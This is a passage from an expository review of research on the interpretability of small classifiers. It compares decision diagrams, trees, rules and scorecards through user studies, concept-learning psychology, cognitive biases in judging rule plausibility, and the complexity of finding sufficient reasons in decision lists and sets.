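In a companion paper, Mues, Baesens and colleagues, in *Decision Diagrams in Machine Learning*, compared diagrams with trees that test the features in the same order. They counted only tests, not leaves:

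| Data | Source of the rules | Tests in diagram | Tests in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Neurorule | 7 | 14 |
| German | Trepan | 7 | 7 |
| First bank | Neurorule | 8 | 12 |
| First bank | Trepan | 14 | 29 |
| Second bank | Neurorule | 11 | 28 |
| Second bank | Trepan | 16 | 51 |

The savings are large in five of the six cases, although they depend on finding a good feature order. The companion paper describes all six diagrams as concise enough "to be easily understood and applied". But it also acknowledges that preferring the compact graph is an assumption, and proposes an experiment to record credit experts' times and mistakes as they classify applicants with diagrams and with trees.

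Seven years later, an experiment by Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues found decision tables easier to use than trees and rules. The team included all four researchers who had made the comparison with tables, but the experiment did not include diagrams.

Researchers still rely on the same assumption. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, represent automatic controllers as diagrams whose nodes can test conditions such as whether a temperature is at most 20. They argue that merging makes a controller easier to explain, because of Occam's razor and because programmers find code without duplicates easier to understand. All three of their research questions concern size, and in half of their cases the diagrams were no larger than the corresponding trees.

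The analogy with code is reasonable, but merging also makes it harder to trace how a node was reached. In a tree, each node has a single line leading into it, so a reader can see which answers led there. In a diagram, several lines can lead to the same node, and they may cross. An experiment on a different kind of drawing suggests that this can slow readers considerably. Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames (1997), in *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements*, showed programmers decision logic in two text formats and two graphical ones. One graphical format was a wiring diagram, in which lines ran from the conditions through symbols for AND, OR and NOT to the outcomes. The nine programmers took 193 seconds on average with the wiring diagrams, compared with 67 seconds for nested if-then text and 57 seconds for a list of outcomes with their conditions.

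The programmers complained that the lines were hard to follow, especially where they crossed. Kiper and colleagues therefore changed the software so that clicking a condition or outcome highlighted the lines connected to it. A second group of nine programmers took 92 seconds with this version, or 104 after an adjustment because this group was faster in general. The highlighting roughly halved the reading time without removing anything from the diagram, so a count of the diagram's parts would not have predicted the improvement.

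Wiring diagrams are harder to use than OBDDs in one respect, because the reader has to combine several signals instead of following one path, so these times don't show that text works better than a drawn OBDD. They do suggest that a test of OBDDs should count line crossings as well as nodes.

Interviews about other kinds of diagrams give mixed evidence on whether size matters. In *Graphionale* (2026), participants found graphs of a language model's reasoning overwhelming when there were too many nodes. They suggested merging redundant nodes, as an OBDD does, and one person wanted three or four layers with three to five nodes each. But participants also complained that many nodes contained whole sentences. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, some people had trouble even with a tree with two features and two layers. One participant wanted to see only their own position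 on the tree, which would again mean highlighting a path rather than removing nodes.

### Six kinds of rule that people learn from examples

Psychologists have studied the link between logical length and difficulty since the 1960s, using concepts that people learn from examples. *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013) reviews this work, starting with experiments by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961). They used objects with three binary features, such as shape, size and colour, and each concept included four of the eight possible objects. Such concepts fall into six types, if those that differ only by swapping features or reversing their values count as the same.

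In some versions, participants guessed object by object and gradually learned the concept. In others, they saw all eight objects with their labels and had to remember which was which. Either way, type I was easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Later experiments have replicated this order many times.

Feldman offered an explanation in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). The Boolean complexity of a concept is the number of literals in the shortest formula for it that uses only AND, OR and NOT. The table shows a lending policy of each type, the length Feldman reported and the shorter lengths later researchers found. The last column gives the number of nodes in the smallest OBDD for each policy.

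| Type | Who gets the loan | Feldman's length | Corrected length | OBDD nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | anyone with a job | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| II | anyone with both a job and savings, or with neither | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| III | with a guarantor, anyone who has savings; without one, anyone who has a job | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| IV | anyone with at least two of the three | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| V | anyone with a job, or with both savings and a guarantor, but not with all three | 6 | 6 | 6 |
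| VI | anyone with one or all three of them | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Feldman's formula lengths match the order of difficulty exactly. To test the idea more widely, Feldman used 41 types of concepts with three or four features. Participants had 10 to 20 seconds to look at drawings of amoebas sorted into examples and non-examples of a species. They then classified the amoebas one at a time from memory, and made more mistakes on concepts with longer formulas.

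People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples, even though a concept and its opposite have the same Boolean complexity. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that length and this labelling together explained about half of the variation in accuracy, and that labelling alone explained almost 20 percentage points of it.

*A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) found shorter formulas than Feldman's for some of the six types, and the corrected lengths no longer predict the right order. The loan policy, which is type IV, shows how a formula can be shortened. Feldman's formula for it amounts to "a job and at least one of the other two, or no job and both of the other two", which takes six literals. Dropping "no job" leaves five and doesn't change the policy, because an applicant with all three gets the loan anyway.

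With the corrected lengths, types II and III tie at four literals, although people find type III harder. They also tie in OBDD nodes, so counting nodes doesn't explain the difference either. Someone learning type II can ignore the guarantor, while type III requires all three features, and neither count reflects this. The lengths also depend on which connectives the formulas may use. Allowing "exclusive or" shortens type VI from ten literals to three without making it easier to learn.

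Goodwin and Johnson-Laird prefer to count mental models. In their account, a learner starts with the cases that belong to the concept and combines those that differ only in an irrelevant feature. The cases left are the mental models, and their number predicts the concept's difficulty. This is close to counting the rules in a decision set whose rules never overlap. The number of models explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data, compared with about 50% for a revised measure that Feldman proposed later and 42% for one by Vigo. All three measures leave much of the variation unexplained, and the number of models also predicts equal difficulty for types II and III.

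### Why learning a concept differs from reading a model

Feldman's participants had to discover the rule and then remember it, whereas a reader only has to apply a rule that is already on paper. Type VI is the hardest of the six types to learn, but anyone with its tree or OBDD can classify an applicant by following three tests, the same number as Ana's case takes under the type IV policy.

Boolean complexity is also a property of the function, not of how it is represented. All four versions of the loan policy have a Boolean complexity of five, so a lender can't use the measure to choose which one to print. It is more relevant to a loan officer who has to memorize the policy or wants to understand it as a whole.

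Even then, people don't seem to store a concept as its shortest formula. In one experiment, people learned how three switches control a light, and only 2% of their descriptions were minimal formulas. Many people used words that the formulas lack, such as "all", "the same position" or a number of switches. One concept that should be difficult according to every theory was easy because people could say that the light comes on when the switches are all on or all off. "Two out of three" is the same kind of description.

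Even a short logical description can mislead readers. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report an experiment that used the description "It's red and it's square, or else it's red", which has just three literals. Here "or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true. Most participants concluded that a red square fits, but a red square makes both parts true, so only red things that are not square fit. People answered accurately on other descriptions of similar form with a similar number of mental models.

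## Do people find smaller models more believable?

A person can read a model without difficulty and still refuse to rely on it. Freitas (2014), in *Comprehensible Classification Models*, gives the example of a decision tree that tests only whether the patient has a fever. No tree with a test in it can be smaller, and anyone can apply this one, but doctors would reject it. Small models are usually quicker to read, but studies that ask people which models they accept do not consistently favour them. In some cases people preferred the larger model, and in others size made no measurable difference.

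### Applying a rule and accepting it

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes three properties that researchers often group together as interpretability. One model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more *justifiable* if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. It is more *plausible* if a user is more likely to accept it as satisfactory or right.

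Two of their examples are about the weather. Anyone can apply the rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days, but it conflicts with what people know about weather. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is just as easy to apply and agrees with experience, yet few people would accept it as an explanation of a forecast. An extreme case is a model that always predicts the most common class, which is impossible to misapply but gives people little reason to find it convincing. It is also the smallest possible model, which is why Yu and colleagues' learner returned one so often.

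Researchers can test comprehensibility with questions that have right answers. Plausibility is a matter of opinion, so they have to ask people how believable they find a model, and people may find a model believable even when it is wrong.

### Freitas's objection

Freitas argues that size is a syntactic property. It depends on how many parts a model has and stays the same if somebody replaces every feature with a different one. Suppose a learning program offers the lender these two rules:

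```
IF savings = 1 AND guarantor = 1   THEN approve
IF savings = 0 AND arrears = 1     THEN approve
```

Each has two literals, so every size formula gives them the same score. A loan officer would accept the first but suspect an error in the second.

Features also differ in how well people understand them. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) contrasts a loan refused for "insufficient income" with one refused for "low character". Each explanation names one feature, but the second tells the applicant very little. The paper develops a questionnaire to measure how well people understand individual features, because no tool for this existed.

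Features that make sense individually may seem unrelated when combined. In an earlier user study by Paulheim, which Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, people rated rules about the quality of living in cities and tended to trust a rule more when its conditions belonged together. For example, a rule that mentions European capitals of culture and the headquarters of many book publishers is entirely about culture. Replacing the publishers with the number of airlines founded in the city leaves the rule the same length, but people find it less plausible. A learner can take this into account by measuring how closely related the names of two features are in a dictionary-like network of words. Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen built such a learner in 2014 and found that it could produce more coherent rules without a significant loss of accuracy.

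Freitas also doubts that there is a single number of rules that is too many for everyone. One user in the literature felt overwhelmed by 41 rules, while another worked through 29,050, which would take about 81 hours at ten seconds per rule. These are anecdotes from separate projects, and the two users may have wanted different things. Someone looking for a few surprising findings can judge the rules one at a time and discard most of them, but someone who has to approve a policy needs to know how its rules work together.

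### Doctors who wanted more conditions

Several cases of people preferring larger models come from medicine. Freitas cites Lavrač (1999) as reporting that some doctors preferred larger decision trees to smaller ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues summarise a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. The experts preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. These explanations listed a weight for every feature, sorted into evidence for and against the diagnosis.

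The experts may have liked the sorting of evidence for and against a prediction as much as the length. A path in a tree gives only the conditions that led to the prediction, so a doctor can't see the evidence against it. Kononenko's comparison changed the length and the sorting at the same time.

Gamberger and Lavrač listed "supporting factors" next to each rule. These are features that the rule does not use but that differ greatly between patients with and without the disease. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors. The factors don't add to the classifier's size, because it doesn't use them to make predictions.

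Michalski's 1983 distinction between discriminative and characteristic rules helps explain why experts might want the extra features. A *discriminative* rule gives just enough to tell one class from the others, such as "an animal with a trunk is an elephant". A *characteristic* rule lists what members of the class have in common, so it adds that elephants are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. The longer rule is better for learning what an elephant is like, although the shorter one is better for recognising one. Programs that minimise literals remove everything that isn't needed to tell the classes apart.

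Fürnkranz and colleagues print two decision lists for recognising poisonous mushrooms, one from a standard learner and one from a learner that favours characteristic rules. According to the printed counts, each list covers 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones:

| Learner | Rules | Conditions | First rule for "poisonous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 | 13 | the odour is foul |
| Favouring characteristic rules | 7 | 35 | white veil, close gills, no bruises, one ring, silky stalk above the ring |

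The characteristic list has fewer rules than the standard list but many more conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues find the characteristic rules intuitively more convincing because the standard list often relies on a single property. That is debatable, since many people would trust a foul smell as a warning sign more than five details about veils and gills, even though the two rules cover almost the same number of mushrooms (2,160 and 2,192).

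### Neurologists and rules that contradict what they know

Freitas reports a study in which Michael Pazzani and colleagues showed learned rules to neurologists. Whether a rule contradicted what the neurologists already knew predicted rejection better than its length did, so experts who reject a rule may not be objecting to its length.

One common violation is a condition that counts in the wrong direction. Doctors expect a worse score on a memory test to count towards a diagnosis of dementia, never against it. A monotonicity constraint prevents a program from using a condition in the wrong direction, even if it fits the training data. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, ran a rule learner with and without such constraints on two medical datasets, one about screening for dementia and one about the risk of intellectual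 disability, and asked experts how willing they would be to use the rules in practice. On average, the experts were more willing to use the rules learned with constraints, which were at least as accurate as the others.

The two-out-of-three loan policy shows how a sensible model can appear to break such a constraint. If somebody turns each path of its tree into a rule, Ana's path becomes

```
IF job = 1 AND savings = 0 AND guarantor = 1   THEN approve
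```

The policy doesn't reward people for having no savings, because an applicant with all three also gets the loan, but this rule makes it look as if it does. Removing "savings = 0" shortens the rule and removes the apparent violation, so here the shorter rule is more believable.

*Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) treats agreement with domain knowledge as a separate criterion from accuracy and comprehensibility, and proposes a measure for it. An expert must first state in which direction each feature should affect the prediction. This takes more work than counting literals, and experts can disagree or be wrong. If doctors insisted on a mistaken belief, requiring the model to agree with it would exclude a correct but surprising rule.

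### Why papers disagree about Allahyari and Lavesson

Both sides of the disagreement over Allahyari and Lavesson's 2011 study can point to real results, because the preference for smaller or larger models reversed between its two datasets. The study asked 100 students to compare pairs of models that tree and rule learners had produced:

| Dataset | Expected knowledge of the subject | Preferred models |
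|---|---|---|
| Labor | good | larger |
| Contact Lenses | poor | smaller |

Allahyari and Lavesson explain the difference by what the students already knew. Someone who knows little about fitting contact lenses has to take each additional condition on trust, which makes the model harder to follow. In a model about employment, additional conditions may even make the decision clearer, because someone who knows the subject can recognise them as relevant.

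This explanation fits the medical cases, in which experts asked for more detail about their own subject. But with only two datasets, any other difference between them could have caused the reversal. The models differed in format as well as size, and the students generally considered trees more understandable than rules. The students stated their preferences without having to use the models, so the study does not show that larger models led to fewer mistakes on the Labor dataset.

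### A choice between two rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people find shorter rules more plausible. They used learning programs to produce 158 pairs of rules in four domains. The rules in each pair differed in length but were about equally reliable in the data and applied to a similar number of cases. In one pair about mushrooms, the short rule predicted "edible" if the mushroom smelled of anise. The long rule did so if the mushroom had broad gills, a stalk that was smooth above the ring, one ring, and a brown spore print.

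The researchers recruited people online in the United States, Britain and Canada and paid them seven US cents per judgment. Participants first had to pass a quiz containing pairs of rules that differed only in the order of their conditions, so there was no reason to prefer either rule. They then said which rule in each pair was more plausible, on a five-level scale with "no preference" in the middle. They did not see how many cases supported each rule. The domains were general, so participants could understand the rules, but they could not reliably check them and had to go by what sounded convincing.

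The table shows how strongly people's preference for a rule was associated with its extra length. Kendall's τ is positive if people tended to prefer the longer rule, negative if they tended to prefer the shorter one, and zero if length was unrelated to preference. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.20 means that when two judgments are compared, the rule with more extra length was preferred more strongly 60% of the time and less strongly 40% of the time.

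| Prediction | Pairs | Judgments | Kendall's τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living in a city | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Whether a film has a good rating | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | <0.001 |

People preferred longer rules in two domains and showed no significant preference in the other two. These results come from 1,002 judgments in the first of five experiments, which together collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people.

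The result for mushrooms is the strongest, but it rests on only ten pairs of rules. The researchers treated every judgment as a separate observation, although many people judged the same pair and one person could judge several. This makes the p-values too small, because agreement among 25 people about one odd pair is little evidence about other rules. The preference may also come partly from thinking about eating the mushrooms, since four checks can feel safer than one even if both rules were equally reliable in the data.

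The domains where length made no difference included some strange rules. One predicted a low risk of traffic accidents for Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries established in 2006. People may find such rules implausible at any length. The participants were also not experts, which the researchers list as a limitation, so the result cannot confirm what the doctors said about short rules.

### Why a longer rule can sound better

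Psychologists have known since the 1980s that added detail can make a statement seem more probable. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked people whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The usual explanation is that people judge how well each statement fits Linda rather than how probable it is.

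Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, consider how twenty such effects might influence the way people read rules. One of the simplest is that people misunderstand "and". In ordinary English, "friends and colleagues" usually means everybody who is either. When Hertwig and colleagues asked people to shade diagrams to show how they understood Linda's description, about a quarter shaded everything that either part covered.

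A reader who mistakes "and" for "or" will think that each new condition makes a rule cover more cases. Suppose 60% of loan applicants have a job, 40% have savings and 30% have a guarantor, and that these are independent. A rule that requires a job and savings covers 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of applicants, and also requiring a guarantor reduces this to 7.2%. The reader would believe that coverage rises from 76% to 83.2%.

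Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a new group the same pairs about cities and mushrooms, along with extra quiz questions in which one rule contained conditions that could not both be true. Anyone who understood "and" should prefer the other rule. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) and remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). However, the harder quiz also excluded many more people, with the failure rate rising from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The remaining participants may have been more careful in general, so the change can't be attributed to their understanding of "and" alone.

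Another possible cause is that a longer rule is more likely to include something the reader considers important. The researchers had other people rate the relevance of individual features and conditions, and compared these ratings with the preferences from the first experiment. For mushrooms, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant feature had the higher rating (τ = 0.27), but slightly tended to prefer the rule whose features had the lower average relevance (τ = −0.11). One would expect this if a single convincing condition can make a rule believable even when its other conditions are weak. However, the relevance ratings for mushrooms came from only 31 people.

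People who recognise only one of two cities tend to guess that it is the larger, so they might also favour a rule that mentions something they have heard of. The researchers used the links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known each condition was, but found no significant relationship between familiarity and plausibility.

Other effects that Kliegr and colleagues review would favour shorter rules. Weak evidence for a conclusion can make people believe it less, so adding a weak condition could make a rule less believable. People also avoid options that contain something unknown, and a longer rule is more likely to include an unfamiliar term. Because some effects favour longer rules and others favour shorter ones, one of them can explain almost any result after the fact. Kliegr and colleagues say that experiments with actual machine learning rules are needed.

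### When preferring the longer rule is a mistake

These explanations weaken the case for longer rules. If people like a rule because they misread "and", a learner that favors such rules will make its models more persuasive but less well understood. Kliegr and colleagues accept that a person who finds a rule plausible may have misunderstood it. They would like people's sense of how plausible a rule is to match how well the data support it.

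The comparison with Linda is limited, because adding a detail can never make a statement about her more probable, while adding a condition to a rule can make its prediction more reliable for the cases it still covers. For example, "applicants with a job and savings repay their loans" may well be true more often than "applicants with a job repay their loans", even though it covers no more applicants. Preferring the longer rule is therefore not a fallacy in itself, but it is a mistake if the reader thinks that the rule covers more cases than it does, or that it has better support than the shorter one when the data show no difference.

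The amount of data behind a rule is where readers seem most likely to go wrong. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the film experiment but now told participants how many films matched each rule and how often the rule had been right. One pair looked like this:

| Rule | Matching films | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language films are bad | 995 | 518 | 52% |
| English-language films released in 2010 are bad | 55 | 29 | 53% |

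By the usual approximation, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the short rule and 13 for the long one. The one-point difference between them is therefore too small to be meaningful, and the estimate for the short rule is much more reliable. Across all the pairs, participants preferred rules with a higher share of correct predictions (τ = 0.24), but the number of films a rule matched had no significant effect (τ = −0.08). Longer rules tend to fit a small group of cases closely, so readers who look only at the percentage of correct predictions will tend to favour them.

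Better wording may prevent some of these errors. Kliegr and colleagues suggest writing "80 of the 100 films that match this rule have a good rating" instead of giving percentages, because people make fewer mistakes with counts. They also suggest replacing "and" with a less ambiguous phrase such as "and also". Paying people for correct answers may help too. In one experiment on the conjunction fallacy, it reduced the share who committed the fallacy from 58% to 33%. Most of these remedies come from general psychology, and the evidence that they work is mixed. The wording changes would make a rule slightly longer on the page without changing its number of literals.

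### One financial model in four forms

In August 2026, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, compared ways of presenting a model while keeping its features the same. They began with equations that multiply features together after raising each to a power. They reduced an equation for loan default from 42 features to seven, and one for fraud in online shopping from six to four, with almost no loss of accuracy. They then rewrote each reduced equation in three simpler forms. For fraud, the four forms were:

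- **Equation:** multiply the four features, raised to the powers 0.56, 0.27, 0.01 and −0.01.
- **Directional rule:** predict fraud when the count for a shared IP address is high, the count for a shared device is high, the sex indicator is 1, and the purchase value is low.
- **Scorecard:** give 5, 2, 1 and 1 points for the same four conditions, and flag the purchase at 8 points or more.
- **Tally:** flag the purchase when all four conditions hold.

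Thirty-six people rated how easy each form was to understand and picked the one they would use in practice. They rated all three simpler forms easier than the equation. Basic understanding hardly differed, since 92% to 100% of answers about the effect of a given condition were correct for every form. Preferences differed by profession. The table covers 14 people with a background in finance or risk and 20 AI researchers, and combines their choices for loans and fraud. The last two columns give a score for predictive performance, where 1 is perfect and guessing would get about 0.1.

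| Form | Finance and risk | AI researchers | Score, loans | Score, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 14% | 10% | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% | 0.642 | 0.639 |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% | 0.329 / 0.300 | 0.333 / 0.291 |

Lumadjeng and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory. If each person made one choice per dataset, the 57% represents 16 choices by 14 people. Still, the difference between the professions is large, and the number of features cannot explain it because all four forms use the same features. Nobody saw the scores, so the AI researchers did not know that they were mostly choosing the least accurate forms.

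The ratings measure how easy the forms feel, not whether readers can apply them. The finance professionals' favourite form, the directional rule, is easy to grasp, but readers cannot use it to reproduce the underlying program's score exactly. The program calculates that score from the exact values, whereas the rule doesn't define a "high" count or include a prediction for when only three of the four conditions hold.

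Respondents also did not have to judge whether the conditions were acceptable. The loan rule counts a high income as a sign of default, a kind of condition that Pazzani's experts might have refused to use. In the original fraud equation, sex has an exponent of only 0.01, so on the researchers' scale, switching the indicator changes the result by about 7%, while the shared IP count can change it almost fifty-fold. The tally gives all four conditions equal weight and requires all of them, so it can never flag a customer whose sex indicator is 0. A bank could find the tally easy to read and still reject it solely because it uses sex this way.

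## Can a small rule model be checked by hand?

A loan officer who classifies an applicant correctly with a decision list may still be unable to say which facts about the applicant decided the outcome. Sometimes the rule that applies gives the answer, but in other cases the officer has to work it out from the rules that did not apply. No known program does this quickly for every decision list or decision set.

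### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Let M(e) be the class that model M predicts for case e. A set A of features is sufficient for that prediction if

M(e′) = M(e) for every case e′ that has the same values as e on A.

It is a sufficient reason if it is also irreducible, meaning that it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. A set B of features is a contrastive explanation if

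M(e′) ≠ M(e) for at least one case e′ that differs from e only on B,

and no smaller part of B would do. By these definitions, Ana's job and guarantor together are her sufficient reason under the loan policy, and each of them alone is a contrastive explanation. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call contrastive explanations "necessary reasons".

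An irreducible reason is not always the smallest one. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example that looks like this with binary features:

```
IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1   THEN refuse
ELSE IF x3 = 0         THEN approve
ELSE                   refuse
```

If all three features are 1, the top rule refuses the applicant, and its two literals are a sufficient reason. But x3 = 1 is also a sufficient reason by itself, because the only rule that approves anyone requires x3 = 0. To be approved, the applicant would have to change x3 and one of the other two features.

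Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, someone could change the prediction without changing any feature in the reason, so the reason would not guarantee the prediction.

### A list with four rules

Ordyniak and colleagues illustrate their definitions with this decision list:

```
1. IF x = 1 AND y = 1        THEN 0
2. ELSE IF x = 0 AND z = 0   THEN 1
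3. ELSE IF y = 0 AND z = 1   THEN 0
4. ELSE                      1
```

Rule 3 applies to the case x = 0, y = 0, z = 1. Its condition happens to be the sufficient reason, because y = 0 also keeps rule 1 from applying and z = 1 keeps rule 2 from applying.

The case x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 is harder. None of the first three rules applies, so the default predicts 1, and the default has no condition to cite as the reason. The reader has to work out why each rule that predicts 0 does not apply. Rule 1 needs x = 1 and y = 1, and it fails only because y = 0. Rule 3 needs y = 0 and z = 1, and it fails only because z = 0. Rule 2 also predicts 1, so it makes no difference whether it applies. The sufficient reason is therefore y = 0 and z = 0. If x changed to 0, rule 2 would apply and the prediction would still be 1.

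A reader who wrote down why each rule failed would include x = 1, because it stops rule 2. The answer would be correct, but it doesn't need x. The contrastive explanations are y alone and z alone, since changing y triggers rule 1 and changing z triggers rule 3.

The same function also has a decision set with two rules:

```
IF x = 0 AND y = 1   THEN 1
IF y = 0 AND z = 0   THEN 1
DEFAULT: 0
```

By the formulas of Ordyniak and colleagues, the list has size 10 and this set has size 5. The set's second rule is the reason that was hidden in the list, so here the smaller model is also easier to check. But when all three features are 0, "x = 0 and z = 0" is another sufficient reason for the prediction, and the set has no rule for it because its two rules already cover every case. A learner that minimises size will leave out such alternative reasons.

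### A test of whether people can find the reason

In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call a model comprehensible if a person can inspect it, without a program, and find a set of features that is sufficient for the prediction but would not be if any feature were removed. They argue that decision trees, lists and sets all fail to meet this standard. It is narrower than comprehensibility in the user studies, where people also classified cases or checked statements.

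The path that a case follows through a decision tree is always enough to determine the prediction, but it can be much longer than necessary. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example from a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, where the path tests five features but two of them are enough. They confirm this by listing the tree's predictions for all eight combinations of the other three.

They also cite a proof that a path can contain all *m* features of a tree when one would suffice. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has at least one of ten documents. The tree checks for the documents one at a time and approves as soon as one is found. An applicant who has only the last document goes through ten tests, although that document alone guarantees the loan. No smaller tree can represent this policy, because the outcome depends on all ten features, so minimising size would not shorten the path. But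 most readers would see the real reason immediately, since only one leaf is labelled "refuse". A redundant path therefore doesn't prove that a person cannot find the reason.

In a decision list, the condition of the rule that applies may not be enough to guarantee the prediction. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) describes a rule that tests features 2, 4 and 6, where an earlier rule could still apply unless feature 1 or feature 3 is also fixed. *No silver bullet* therefore suggests a recipe that always gives a sufficient set of feature values. The reader takes all the literals of the rule that applies and, for each earlier rule that predicts a different class, adds the first feature whose value keeps that rule from applying.

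The result can still contain superfluous features, because rules further down the list may predict the same class. In *No silver bullet*, this list serves as an example:

```
IF x1 = 0 AND x2 = 0                                        THEN 0
ELSE IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 AND x3 = 0                        THEN 1
ELSE IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 AND x3 = 1 AND x4 = 1 AND x5 = 1  THEN 1
ELSE IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 AND x4 = 0                        THEN 1
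ELSE IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 AND x5 = 0                        THEN 1
ELSE                                                        0
```

If all five features are 1, the long rule in the middle applies and the recipe returns all five. But x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 are enough, because if any of the other features changes, another rule for class 1 applies. The whole list means "1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, otherwise 0". A list with one rule and a default could replace it, reducing the size from 22 to 4, and that rule would be the reason. A learner that minimised size would have removed the redundancy in this example, but minimising size cannot remove the redundancy in the ten-document tree.

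Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conjecture, without proof, that for any fixed method of finding reasons by hand, someone could construct a decision list on which the method returns superfluous features.

### Why it can be hard to change a list's prediction

A refused applicant may want to know whether any change at all would lead to approval. *No silver bullet* proves that this question is NP-complete for decision lists. This means that a proposed change is easy to check, but no known method always answers the question quickly.

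The proof starts from satisfiability, the question of whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of literals. A shorter construction by Ignatiev and Marques-Silva shows the idea. They turn each clause into a rule that applies exactly when the clause is false. Take the formula

(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c) AND (NOT b OR NOT c)

The clause "a OR b" is false when both are 0, so it becomes the first rule below, and the other two clauses follow in the same way:

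```
IF a = 0 AND b = 0        THEN refuse
ELSE IF a = 1 AND c = 0   THEN refuse
ELSE IF b = 1 AND c = 1   THEN refuse
ELSE                      approve
```

An applicant with a = b = c = 0 is refused under the first rule. To be approved, the applicant needs a combination of values that matches none of the three rules, and any such combination makes the formula true. A quick method for deciding whether a refusal can be changed would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly. Anyone can check a proposed combination by running it through the list.

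With three features this is a small puzzle, and a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 solves it. But avoiding one rule can trigger another. Setting a to 1 avoids the first rule but triggers the second unless c also changes, and once c changes, b can't be 1. With fifty features and two hundred such rules, a reader could follow these consequences for a long time without knowing whether a solution exists.

The proof in *No silver bullet* adds a feature and a few rules, but the problem is hard for the same reason. Each rule needs at most a few literals, so the result holds even when the conditions are short and simple.

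### Which models are easy to explain

For a tree, a program can find a sufficient reason by starting with all the feature values and trying to drop them one at a time. After each attempt, it ignores the branches that contradict the remaining values. If all the remaining leaves have the same class, the dropped value was unnecessary.

If the program drops savings from Ana's case, it can reach two leaves in the loan tree, and both are approvals. If it then drops her job, it can reach a refusal, so it has to keep the job. The same happens with the guarantor. The program is left with "job and guarantor" after three attempts, each taking one pass through the tree.

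It is also easy to find the smallest change that would alter a tree's prediction. The program compares the case with the path to each leaf of the other class and picks the leaf with the fewest mismatches. Ana's case has one mismatch with the first of the three refusal leaves (her job), one with another (her guarantor), and three with the last.

Ordyniak and colleagues work out how difficult these problems are for each model type. In the table, "fast" means the time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. "Hard" means no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

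| Problem | Trees and OBDDs | Decision sets and lists |
|---|---|---|
| Find an irreducible sufficient reason | fast | hard |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | hard | hard |
| Find an irreducible contrastive explanation | fast | hard |
| Find a smallest contrastive explanation | fast | hard |

The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even in a tree because several requirements can overlap. Suppose a case has the value 0 on every feature, and the tree gives the other class to a few specific combinations of 1s. To rule out a combination, the reason must fix at least one of that combination's features at 0. Ruling out every combination with as few features as possible is the hitting set problem, which is known to be hard. With 30 features, a program can quickly try all 4,525 sets of one, two or three features, but that is too many for a person to check by hand.

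For decision sets and lists, even an irreducible reason is hard to find. This is partly because the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the model predicts the same class for every case, so a program that finds reasons must be able to detect this. It can do so in a tree by looking at the leaves, but in a decision set it must work out whether the rules together cover every possible case, which is hard even if no rule has more than three literals.

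The same difference affects people who want to verify a claim about a model. They can check that a lender's decision set never approves anyone without a job by reading its approving rules one by one. That may not be enough to check that it always approves people with a job, because rules such as "job and savings" and "job and no savings" guarantee this only in combination. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva note that the "never" question is easy for such a set and the "always" question is hard. For a decision list, even deciding whether it approves anyone at all is NP-complete.

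Ordyniak and colleagues are surprised that models which look simpler than trees are harder to explain, and they see no real difference between sets and lists in this respect. The independence of rules that Lakkaraju and colleagues valued in decision sets doesn't help much with the default class, because every default prediction depends on none of the rules applying.

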